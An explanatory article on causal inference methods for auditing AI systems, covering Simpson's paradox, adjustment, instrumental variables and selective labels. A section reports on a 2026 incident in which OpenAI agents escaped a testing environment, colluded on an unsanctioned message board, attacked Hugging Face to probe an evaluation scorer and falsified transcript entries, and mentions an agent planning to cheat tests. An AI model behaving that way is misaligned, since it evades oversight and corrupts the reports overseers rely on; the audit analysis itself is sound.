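# Causal inference methods for auditing AI systems: what observational and interventional audits can and cannot establish

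## What makes an audit a causal question

An AI audit examines an AI system so that people can hold someone, usually its developer or the organisation that uses it, accountable for how it behaves. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations. Auditors count as independent under this definition if they work separately from the team that built the system, even if the same company employs both. Regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies carry out such audits on systems ranging from hiring software to chatbots.

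Causal inference is the study of how to use data and assumptions to learn what effect one thing has on another. Auditors need it because they can't answer their readers' questions with only a list of outputs. A regulator who learns that a hiring tool gave women lower scores will ask whether the applicants' sex caused the lower scores, and whether the next employer to buy the tool should expect the same result.

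New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates the difference between descriptive, causal and predictive claims. The law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, using historical data from the tool's actual use. Artificial test cases are allowed only when there are too few records. Suppose the tool selected 20% of the men and 15% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.75. This is a descriptive claim, and good records are enough to establish it. The claim that the tool would have selected more of these women if their applications had carried men's names is causal. The ratio doesn't establish it, because the men and women may have applied for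 different jobs or had different experience. The claim that the tool will select women at three quarters of the men's rate at another firm is predictive. It can be accurate without any causal knowledge if the other firm's applicants resemble the first firm's, but it can be badly wrong if they don't.

The three claims need different support, but readers can easily confuse them when given a single published score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what evaluators may infer from test results, states that causal claims require causal identification (explained below) and that predictive claims require validation that matches the situation of interest.

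### Potential outcomes and the missing half of the data

The standard vocabulary for causal questions comes from statistics. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets it out, building on work by Donald Rubin. The population consists of units, which in an audit might be chats, job applications or users. Each unit could receive a treatment or a control condition, and the outcome is whatever the auditor measures afterwards. Every unit u therefore has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under the treatment and Y_c(u) under the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

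An effect is always relative to an alternative. The claim "the new system prompt caused the refusal" is incomplete until someone specifies which prompt the new one replaced.

Holland also requires that each unit could have received either condition. On his account, schooling can cause a pupil's test score, but race or gender cannot, because the pupil could not have had a different race or gender. Auditors of hiring tools usually avoid this problem by making the application the unit and the name on it the treatment. This creates another difficulty, which *Compared to What?* (2026) describes for language models. A variable such as gender has to enter the prompt in some particular wording, so the auditor always changes the variable and its wording together.

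Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of a single unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The usual response is to estimate the average effect over the population instead, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c). But the records contain only the average outcome among units that got the treatment and the average among units that got the control. Holland calls the difference between these two averages the prima facie effect. It equals the true average effect if treatment assignment was independent of the potential outcomes, and randomisation, the assignment of conditions by lottery, is the best-known way to arrange that. A factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome is called a confounder, and when one is present, the prima facie effect will usually be wrong.

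An average effect may not describe what happens to a particular user, whether or not the audit is randomised. If an update makes a chatbot safer for most users but more dangerous for a few, the average effect may look excellent and still be, as Holland says of such cases, irrelevant to the unit of interest.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For the hiring tool, it might be the average change in score when a woman's name replaces a man's, over all applications that one employer received last year. The estimand is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. More data cannot fix a failure of identification. With an unmeasured confounder, for example, even a million records give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

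### Two versions of a chatbot

An invented example illustrates these points with numbers. A company runs two versions of a chatbot, and a router reads each user's opening message and sends the chat to version A or version B. The staff believe that B handles sensitive subjects such as self-harm or medication better, so they have set the router to send most of those chats to B. The same automatic filter flags harmful replies from both versions. After 2,000 chats, an auditor receives these records.

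| Topic | A: chats | A: flagged | B: chats | B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 9 (1%) | 500 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Sensitive | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) |

Version B has a lower flag rate than version A on both routine and sensitive chats, but its overall flag rate is more than twice A's. This happens because half of B's chats were sensitive, compared with a tenth of A's, and sensitive chats draw about ten times as many flags whichever version answers them.

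Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of confirmed cases ended in death in Italy than in China, even though the share was higher in China within every age group.

The overall rates in the table are conditional probabilities, written P(y|x), which give the probability of outcome y among cases where x is observed. Here P(flag|A) is 1.9% and P(flag|B) is 4.4%. An operator choosing between versions needs P(y|do(x)) instead, the probability of y if someone sets x for every case. A causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to what it directly affects, helps show the difference. Here arrows run from topic to version (the router), from topic to flag and from version to flag. When the router chooses the version, seeing that a chat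 went to B tells us something about its topic, but when someone sets the version for every chat, the arrow from topic to version is removed and the version no longer gives any information about the topic.

If topic is the only confounder, the auditor can compute the second quantity from the records using adjustment by groups. This means averaging the topics' flag rates, with each rate weighted by that topic's share of all chats, regardless of which version they went to.

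P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

Here z stands for the topic. Of the 2,000 chats, 70% were routine, so the rate for A is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, and the rate for B is 0.7 × 0.8% + 0.3 × 8% = 2.96%. The filter would have flagged about 74 chats if the operator had sent them all to A, and about 59 if it had sent them all to B. It actually flagged 63, with some chats going to A and others to B.

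The size of B's advantage depends on the population that the estimand names.

| Mix of chats | All to A | All to B | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% routine (A's actual mix) | 1.9% | 1.52% | 0.38 points |
| 70% routine (all 2,000 chats) | 3.7% | 2.96% | 0.74 points |
| 50% routine (an equal mix) | 5.5% | 4.4% | 1.1 points |

B cuts the flag rate by a fifth in every row of the table, but its benefit in percentage points nearly triples from the top row to the bottom. An auditor who reports "the effect" of the new version without naming the mix of chats and the measure has not specified the estimand. The raw comparison is misleading because B's chats were harder. A would have had a rate of 5.5% on those chats, and B lowers that by 1.1 points. The harder chats add 3.6 points, so B's raw rate is 2.5 points higher than A's.

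Suppose the numbers in the first table are the same, but the company assigns users to versions by lottery instead of through a router. B has a warmer manner and asks people about their lives, so half its chats turn to sensitive subjects, compared with a tenth of A's. Version now affects topic, which makes topic a mediator, a step on the path by which version affects the outcome. Adjusting for topic would remove part of the harm that the auditor is looking for. The overall rates are therefore the right ones to use, and B raises the flag rate from 1.9% to 4.4%.

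Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Lindley and Novick with showing in 1981 that the combined table can be the right one to use in one context and the separate tables in another, even when the data are the same. To choose between them, Pearl applies his back-door criterion to the causal diagram. Under this criterion, the auditor adjusts for factors that block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, and does not adjust for anything the treatment affects. The diagram has to come from outside the data, because no statistical test on these 2,000 records could distinguish the router story from the lottery story. The auditor therefore has to ask the company's engineers how chats reached each version.

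Adjusting for topic does not guarantee the right answer in the router example either. The router may have sent the worst of the sensitive chats to B, in which case B is better than it looks, or to A. Pearl shows that each additional factor in an analysis can reverse the result again. For example, students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades at every given age, and higher grades again within each band of age and parental income. Assigning chats by lottery avoids this problem because no other factor, recorded or not, then influences which model receives a chat. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the number of chats grows.

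### From the average to the single case

Randomised comparisons provide evidence about rates, but accountability often depends on explaining a single event. Joshi and colleagues separate these questions using Pearl's three-rung ladder, which they illustrate with a model's refusals. If a pattern in the model's internal activity predicts refusal, that is an association. If researchers overwrite the pattern and the refusal rate changes, they have shown the effect of an intervention under the conditions they tested. They pose a counterfactual question when they ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next.

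Outside investigators of a real incident may have little ability to test what caused it. In 2026 autonomous agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so whatever they learned about the course of events, they could not rerun the model with one condition changed to see whether the break-in still happened.

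### A subject that can take both treatments

An auditor who can choose an AI system's inputs can submit the same application a thousand times under a man's name and a thousand times under a woman's. A medical researcher cannot make the equivalent comparison, because a patient who has taken a drug cannot also be observed without having taken it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a GPT model played survey respondents, even claims that its analysis need not rely on the potential-outcomes framework, since the researcher can always observe the same simulated subject in either condition.

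Running a language model once under each condition does not necessarily reveal both potential outcomes. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so each run is one draw from a distribution, and it takes repeated runs to show how the two distributions differ. The runs also happen one after the other, a situation Holland illustrated with a light switch. Anyone who flicks the switch feels sure of having seen both potential outcomes, but that confidence depends on two assumptions. The first is temporal stability, which means that the response to a condition does not depend on when it is applied. If the light had been flickering on its own, for example, the experiment would prove little. The second is causal transience, which means that exposure to one condition does not affect the response to the next.

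A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh comes close to causal transience, but an agent that keeps notes or edits files between runs does not, unless the auditor resets everything it has changed. Temporal stability depends largely on the provider, who can change the system without changing its name. Such a change is known as drift.

A system may also react to being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, need not spoil a comparison between two test runs, because it can be present equally in both. But it can make the test results a poor guide to ordinary use. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that the members of a human hiring panel can disguise their preferences in front of an auditor, whereas the results of an audit by queries alone are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries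 the system that the public uses, and if that system treats an auditor like anyone else. Cen's later paper with Goyal and Ho includes the detection of manipulation as one of three test tasks, in which the auditor has to decide whether a developer has reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. In their experiments, on small classifiers that they had trained themselves, access to the model's internal layers was decisive for that task.

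Auditors and researchers therefore disagree about how much evidence an audit needs. Some auditors trust records of systems in use, where the users and the stakes are real. Others want experiments on inputs, in which the auditor changes one thing and compares the results. Researchers who study model internals want experiments on the internal state, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Some hold that no amount of querying can certify a model as safe. They disagree on four questions: whether observation and experiment agree about the same system, whether the system stays the same after the audit, whether a model behaves the same during testing, and whether results carry over to other users and settings.

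## The case for auditing systems in use

Auditors who work from records do so because harm happens when a system is in use. A hiring tool recommends rejecting real applicants, and the employer chose the tool's settings and may or may not follow its advice. An auditor who sends the tool invented applications learns how it scores them, but has to assume that real applicants' careers, the employer's settings and whether it follows the advice make no difference.

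Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, develop this worry from the history of audit studies, the field experiments social scientists use to measure discrimination. Early researchers often worked with community groups and sent people to look for homes and jobs in person. Researchers later switched to made-up applications, which gave them tighter control and larger samples but a narrower view. In one review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 looked at job offers. Most stopped at the invitation to interview, although the review found substantial further discrimination after that stage.

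An algorithm is usually one stage in a longer process. Judges, for example, follow the recommendations of risk-assessment software inconsistently, which can add a bias that no test of the software would detect. Customers may also not use the settings a vendor recommends. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the recommended confidence threshold of 99%. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the default, and so probably what customers used. The ACLU's test was a controlled one on chosen photographs, but the dispute was about which settings police forces use, and only evidence from use could settle that. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits may be most meaningful when they assess bias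 in "actual, not optimal" conditions.

They also argue that paired tests can miss disparities that arise from other differences between groups. A paired test changes the name on an application and holds everything else fixed. If the tool never reads the name, the test will find no effect, yet the tool may still mark applicants down for career breaks, which more women than men have. US law calls it disparate treatment when a decision-maker takes a trait such as sex into account, and disparate impact when a rule that ignores the trait still gives one group worse outcomes. Most algorithmic audits look for disparate impact, so they leave the differences between groups in place and measure how each group fares. Some scholars go further and argue that race and gender shape so much of a person's life that changing only the name on an application barely tests the effect of either.

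Vecchione and colleagues also take the objections seriously. If an audit has no controls, an employer can always answer that the groups differed in qualifications. The result also depends on whose records the auditor used. In 2020, an auditing firm reported finding no bias in an assessment tool sold by the hiring company HireVue, but it gave no details of the data, so readers could not tell which applicants the finding applied to.

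### Tracing a disparity to its source

The best-known audit based on records concerns software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing support and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the risk scores, insurance claims and health records of primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

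The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

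The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who changed only the race in a patient's file would have seen the same score and might have cleared the algorithm.

The researchers could explain this disparity because they knew the target variable, the quantity the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's medical costs over the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm was predicting costs as intended. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a ranking by expected cost tends to put a Black patient below an equally sick White patient. An auditor with only the scores and health records would have found the same disparity, but could as easily have blamed the choice of inputs or a shortage of Black patients in the training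 data.

The researchers then checked this explanation by training new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Although it uses historical records, this step is an experiment on the training procedure, and it is the study's best evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap. The manufacturer later confirmed the disparity in national data on 3.7 million patients. Using a target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

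The records did not show why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Doctors may have offered them less treatment, or they may have had more trouble getting to a doctor or trusted the health system less. The manufacturer could change the target without knowing the reason, but a hospital could do little to close the gap in care without knowing it.

### A ratio without a cause

The audits that New York City requires under Local Law 144 are much more limited than this. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool gives scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, though the city's law sets no pass mark.

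The low ratio in the earlier example could have had several causes, each calling for a different remedy. A ratio can also look perfect when the tool is biased. Suppose a tool that scored only experience would select 25% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants, because the women have more experience. If the real tool lowers women's scores so that it selects only 20% of them, the impact ratio is exactly 1.

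The ratio is still useful. It is easy to calculate, it covers the people the tool actually assessed, and a low value gives a regulator good reason to ask for more information. But an employer that publishes a ratio near 1 has not shown that sex does not affect its tool's results.

### What adjustment assumes

An auditor who wants a cause from records alone has to compare like with like, as in the earlier example of two chatbot versions, where adjusting for topic reversed the result. This takes two assumptions. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Among cases that match on the measured factors Z, which treatment T a case received must tell us nothing about its potential outcomes:

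(Y_t, Y_c) ⊥ T | Z

The second is overlap, which means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment:

0 < P(T = t | Z = z) < 1

In the chatbot example, the router sent 500 sensitive chats to version B and 100 to version A. If it had sent all 600 to B, the auditor would have no data on A's flag rate for sensitive chats, which the adjustment formula requires. Statistical software will often fill in the missing rate without a warning, by extending the pattern in A's routine chats to sensitive ones. It is safer to narrow the estimand to routine chats and tell the reader so.

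Auditors can check overlap by counting cases, but they cannot check for unmeasured confounders that way. Adding a factor to Z may remove a confounder, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve, because it splits the records into smaller groups and more of those groups will contain only one version.

What an auditor can do about an unmeasured confounder is work out how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) proposed a measure for this called the E-value. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1, it is

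E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

After adjustment for topic, the flag rate was 3.7% for A and 2.96% for B, a risk ratio of 1.25. The E-value is about 1.81, which means that to cancel B's advantage, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both the version and the flags by risk ratios of about 1.81 each, or more weakly to one and more strongly to the other. A router that also sorted sensitive chats by severity could well create links that strong, so B's advantage is fragile unless the engineers can rule out such sorting.

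Auditors working with real records can easily adjust for a mediator, which is the mistake to avoid in the lottery version of the chatbot example. An auditor of the health algorithm might have compared Black and White patients with equal medical spending, reasoning that spending measures need. The two groups' scores would have looked about the same, even if poor access to care had lowered Black patients' spending.

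Another error is to study only the flagged cases. Of the 63 flagged chats in the chatbot example, 44 came from version B, and an auditor who received only those 63 could not learn that B did better on both kinds of topic. Selecting on flags can also make unrelated things look related. If 100 of 1,000 chats have hostile users, 100 have faulty answers, and the two are unrelated, 10 chats would have both. A filter that flags any chat with either problem would flag 190. Among those, 10% of the answers to hostile users are faulty, compared with all of the answers to polite users, because a chat with a polite user is flagged only if the answer is faulty. The auditor might conclude that hostility improves the chatbot's answers. Selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone records, cause similar problems.

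### What logs show about a single incident

Rates and ratios do little to explain why a single event happened. For AI agents, which can take thousands of steps on one task, investigators use logs of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Many logs also include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests.

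Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that benchmark scores show what an agent achieved, but only logs show how and why. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. They are writing about benchmark runs, but the point also applies to systems in use. They also observe that the burden of proof depends on the purpose. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. Explaining why it does so takes more evidence, because it requires some idea of what the agent would have done otherwise.

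The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from logs. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of security exercises and meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

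The logs are strong evidence about the order of events and what the agents knew. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained like that. OpenAI was running no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The timing counts against the more obvious explanation that they wanted to steal the answers, because they could already produce them before the attack.

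To study motives more closely, the investigators had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. The labels could overlap. Of the 100 attackers, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' runs, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. These counts cover only the reasons the attackers wrote down. An attacker that wrote only about the scorer might have joined only because hundreds of others were doing the same, and we cannot tell from its transcript whether this was so.

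The usual remedy would be a comparison group, but METR analysed only transcripts from agents that had used the message board, so its data cannot show what set them apart from the thousands that never did. There is little variation within the group either. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. This is close to a failure of overlap, because very few agents stayed out to serve as a comparison.

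OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares all 898 exercises. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The difficulty of the exercises very likely played a part, but how it did so is less clear. An agent with a task it can't solve may look for ways to cheat, but it also keeps running after others have finished, which gives it more time to come across the board.

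About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, the model summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators did not have time to check the motive labels in detail.

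A replay with one condition changed would test the stated motives directly. The investigator would cut a transcript just before the agent joined the attack and have the same model continue from that point many times. Half the continuations would start from the original transcript, and the other half would start from a copy with an added sentence saying that the scorer checks only the answer. The unchanged half is necessary because the model might not join again even under the original conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 unchanged continuations joined the attack. If only 30 of 100 joined with the added sentence, the belief about the scorer was a large part of why the agent joined at that point in the run. If 90 still joined, the reason that nearly all the agents gave was not why they joined. Other replays could remove the messages from peers, or let the agent report that its exercise was impossible.

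Nobody could run this on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that even its own researchers had no access. A replay of one agent also holds the other agents' messages fixed, so it can show why that agent joined a crowd but not whether the attack would have happened without the message board. To learn that, investigators would have to rerun the whole population of agents, and each rerun would count as a single observation.

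The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says agents began to communicate without permission because they had generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together. It reports that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Many other things change during a training run, so the rise alone does not establish the cause. To test its explanation, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the collaborative training and count how often its agents left messages for one another.

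## Instrumental variables and natural experiments

An auditor can adjust only for confounders that somebody recorded. Economists with the same problem often look for a natural experiment, an event that changed the treatment for reasons unconnected with the outcome, such as a lottery for school places or a rota that assigns judges to cases. They call the variable that shifted the treatment an instrument. The auditor doesn't need to know what the hidden confounders are, because the instrument is unrelated to them.

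### A fallback between two models

Suppose a service answers prompts with either a small, cheap model or a large one. A router scores each prompt's difficulty and normally sends the easiest 20% to the small model. An automatic filter marks 1% of the small model's answers and 3.5% of the large model's as unsafe, or 3.0% overall. The small model's rate may be lower because it gets easier prompts, and the auditor doesn't have the difficulty scores needed to adjust for this.

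The large model also has a rate limit, a cap on how many prompts it can take in a given time. When traffic reaches the cap, prompts of medium difficulty fall back to the small model. The small model's share of prompts rises to 70%, and the overall rate of unsafe answers rises to 4.0%. If fallback periods are otherwise like normal ones, moving half of all prompts to the small model added one unsafe answer per hundred prompts. All of that increase came from the prompts that moved, so the small model's unsafe rate on them must be 1.0/0.5 = 2 percentage points higher than the large model's.

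In symbols, let Z be 1 during a fallback and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 if the small model answers, and let Y be 1 if the answer is unsafe. The estimate is

(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0]) = (4.0% − 3.0%) / (70% − 20%) = 2 points

Statisticians call this ratio the Wald estimator. Sorting the prompts by difficulty shows what it measures.

| Prompts | Share | Normal period | Fallback period |
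|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | small model, 1% unsafe | small model, 1% unsafe |
| Medium | 50% | large model, 2% unsafe | small model, 4% unsafe |
| Hard | 30% | large model, 6% unsafe | large model, 6% unsafe |
| All | 100% | 3.0% unsafe | 4.0% unsafe |

Easy prompts go to the same model in both periods, as do hard prompts, so they add the same amount to the overall unsafe rate in each period and subtraction removes them. The difference that remains is the effect on medium prompts multiplied by their share of all prompts, so dividing by that share gives the effect. Cases that an instrument moves are called compliers, and the ratio gives the average effect for them alone, which is called the local average treatment effect. Comparing the models directly would mislead, because the small model looks safer in both periods even though it doubles the unsafe rate on medium prompts. Even during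 a fallback, 3.1% of the small model's answers are unsafe, compared with 6% of the large model's.

The calculation relies on four conditions. Relevance means the instrument changes the treatment, as the fallback does. Independence means the instrument is as good as random, so prompts sent during fallbacks resemble those sent at other times. The exclusion restriction means the fallback affects safety only by changing which model answers. *Causal Inference for Qualitative Outcomes* (2025) explains that monotonicity rules out defiers, which are cases where the instrument changes the treatment in the opposite direction.

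Defiers can make the ratio meaningless. Suppose the fallback moved 60% of prompts to the small model but moved another 10% to the large one, and that the small model raises the unsafe rate by 2 points on the first group and 8 points on the second. The fallback would then raise the overall unsafe rate by 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.4 points and the small model's share of prompts by 50 points. The ratio would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 points, less than the effect on either group.

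### When the fallback is a bad instrument

Auditors can check relevance by counting, but they cannot confirm independence or exclusion with any statistic. A service reaches its rate limit when it is busy, and people who write at peak hours may ask about different things. If their prompts would raise the rate of unsafe answers by 0.5 points whichever model replied, only half of the observed increase would come from the change of model, and the true effect would be 1 point. The fallback itself might have no direct influence on safety, so exclusion could hold while independence fails. *Unconfoundedness as an Information Constraint* (2026) describes the same combination in eligibility rules, which may have no direct effect on people's outcomes but still favour more motivated people.

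Exclusion fails if the service also saves capacity during fallbacks in another way, such as by dropping the earlier part of long conversations. A model of any size may give dangerous advice about medication if it no longer has the user's first message, in which she mentioned that she was pregnant. *The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) describes the general problem that an instrument may change how people experience a treatment as well as whether they get it. The auditor could still report the effect of a fallback as a whole, but could not attribute it to the small model.

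Dividing by the share of prompts that moved magnifies any error. A disturbance of 0.5 points becomes an error of 1 point when half the prompts move, but it would become an error of 10 points if only 5% had moved. Sampling error is magnified in the same way. With 10,000 prompts in each period, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from about 1 to 3 points, but it would be about 20 points wide if the fallback had moved only 5% of prompts.

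An auditor can look for signs that the comparison is biased. Comparing the minutes just before and just after the limit takes effect keeps the time of day nearly constant. If the engineers can supply difficulty scores for a sample of prompts, the auditor can also check the easy ones, which always go to the small model, so their unsafe rate should stay at 1%. If it rises during fallbacks, either the users differ or the service changed something else. A steady rate is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the medium prompts are comparable.

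Even a perfect instrument cannot show what would happen if the company retired the large model, which a regulator may want to know. That depends on how the small model handles hard prompts, which it never received. Estimating an average effect for all cases requires further assumptions about how much effects vary (*Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, 2025). Without them, the small model's unsafe rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% on hard prompts, and from 2.2% to 32.2% on all prompts. If the auditor assumes that the small model is no safer than the large one on hard prompts, the lower bound for all prompts rises to 4.0%. Applying the 2-point estimate to another company's users would raise further transportability problems.

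### How many clicks a recommendation causes

Researchers have used instruments to study deployed recommender systems. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, asked how many of the visits that Amazon's recommendations appear to generate would have happened without them. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have been planning to search for a hat anyway. The researchers call such clicks convenience clicks, and logs alone cannot distinguish them from clicks that the recommendation caused.

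The researchers used sudden surges in traffic to a product's Amazon page as the instrument. A surge brings extra people to the page, and some of them click on the recommendations. But surges can violate the exclusion restriction. When the writer George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, viewers may also have become interested in his older books and would have looked for them even without Amazon's recommendations. The researchers therefore kept only surges during which direct traffic to the recommended products, through searches and ordinary browsing, stayed roughly constant.

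The data covered 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million people over nine months. A product's traffic counted as a surge when its daily visits reached at least five times their median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the average of the week before, with some further conditions to exclude flukes. Of the 4,774 surges found, 4,314 passed the test of steady direct traffic. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits gave a causal click-through rate of about 3%.

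At that rate, recommendations would have caused only about a quarter of the clicks from the same products' pages in the week before each surge. At least three quarters would probably have occurred anyway. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes that no ordinary visitor was already interested in the recommended product, which makes the share of caused clicks as large as possible.

The figure may not apply to Amazon as a whole. Products with surges were more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of e-books, and their visitors were more likely to have a strong interest in that type of product. The test of steady direct traffic also favours products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. The researchers found some support for their estimate, which implies that recommendations cause about 8% of Amazon's traffic, in a randomised experiment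 on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two results come from different sites and measure slightly different quantities.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Some audits lack outcomes for the people who were rejected. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have worked. This problem, called selective labels, makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm treats equally qualified people alike, because the auditor knows how qualified people were only if an earlier decision-maker accepted them.

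Bail is the best-studied case. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court can observe whether defendants miss a hearing or are arrested for a new crime only if they are released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used differences between judges to make up for the missing data. They studied 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. They built their own algorithm by training a standard machine-learning model on the released defendants. It predicted misconduct from the current charge and the criminal record, without race, ethnicity or sex. They set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual release rate.

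They wanted to estimate the difference in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. Let Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when released, and let T be 1 if the algorithm recommends release. For each race r, the calculation needs two averages that the records don't directly provide:

μ_r = E[Y* | r], the share who would commit misconduct

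ρ_r = E[T·Y* | r], the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release

With two races, this makes four unknown quantities, or moments. Everything else is known, because the algorithm can score detained defendants too. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommends release for a share ρ_r/μ_r. Among those who would not, the share is (E[T | r] − ρ_r)/(1 − μ_r). The researchers average the racial gaps in these two shares, weighting them by how common misconduct is among all defendants.

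Arnold and colleagues estimated the missing moments by comparing judges. Defendants who come to the same court at the same time get a judge more or less at random, so each judge faces a similar mix of people, but some judges release many more than others. If a judge released everyone, μ_r and ρ_r could be calculated directly from that judge's cases, but no judge does, so the researchers extrapolated. As a hypothetical example, suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 26%, 29% and 32% of the people they release. Extending the line to a judge who releases 100% gives a misconduct rate of 35%. The researchers extrapolated separately for each race and each moment, fitting a flexible curve rather than a single straight line.

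| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and get a release recommendation (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release recommendations among those who would commit misconduct (ρ/μ) | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, averaged over those who would and would not commit it. This was 76.0% of the raw gap of 10.4 points. The working paper (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) gave these figures as 8 points and 77%. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk-assessment tool, produced a gap of 6.7 points. The disparity was concentrated among people who would commit misconduct, and the gap among those who would not was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who looked only at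 defendants who would not commit misconduct might have reported no discrimination.

When the researchers repeated the calculation using only released defendants, the gap was only 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore biased the estimate only slightly in New York, where judges release most people. An auditor could not have known this without making the correction, and the error might be much larger in a court that detains most defendants.

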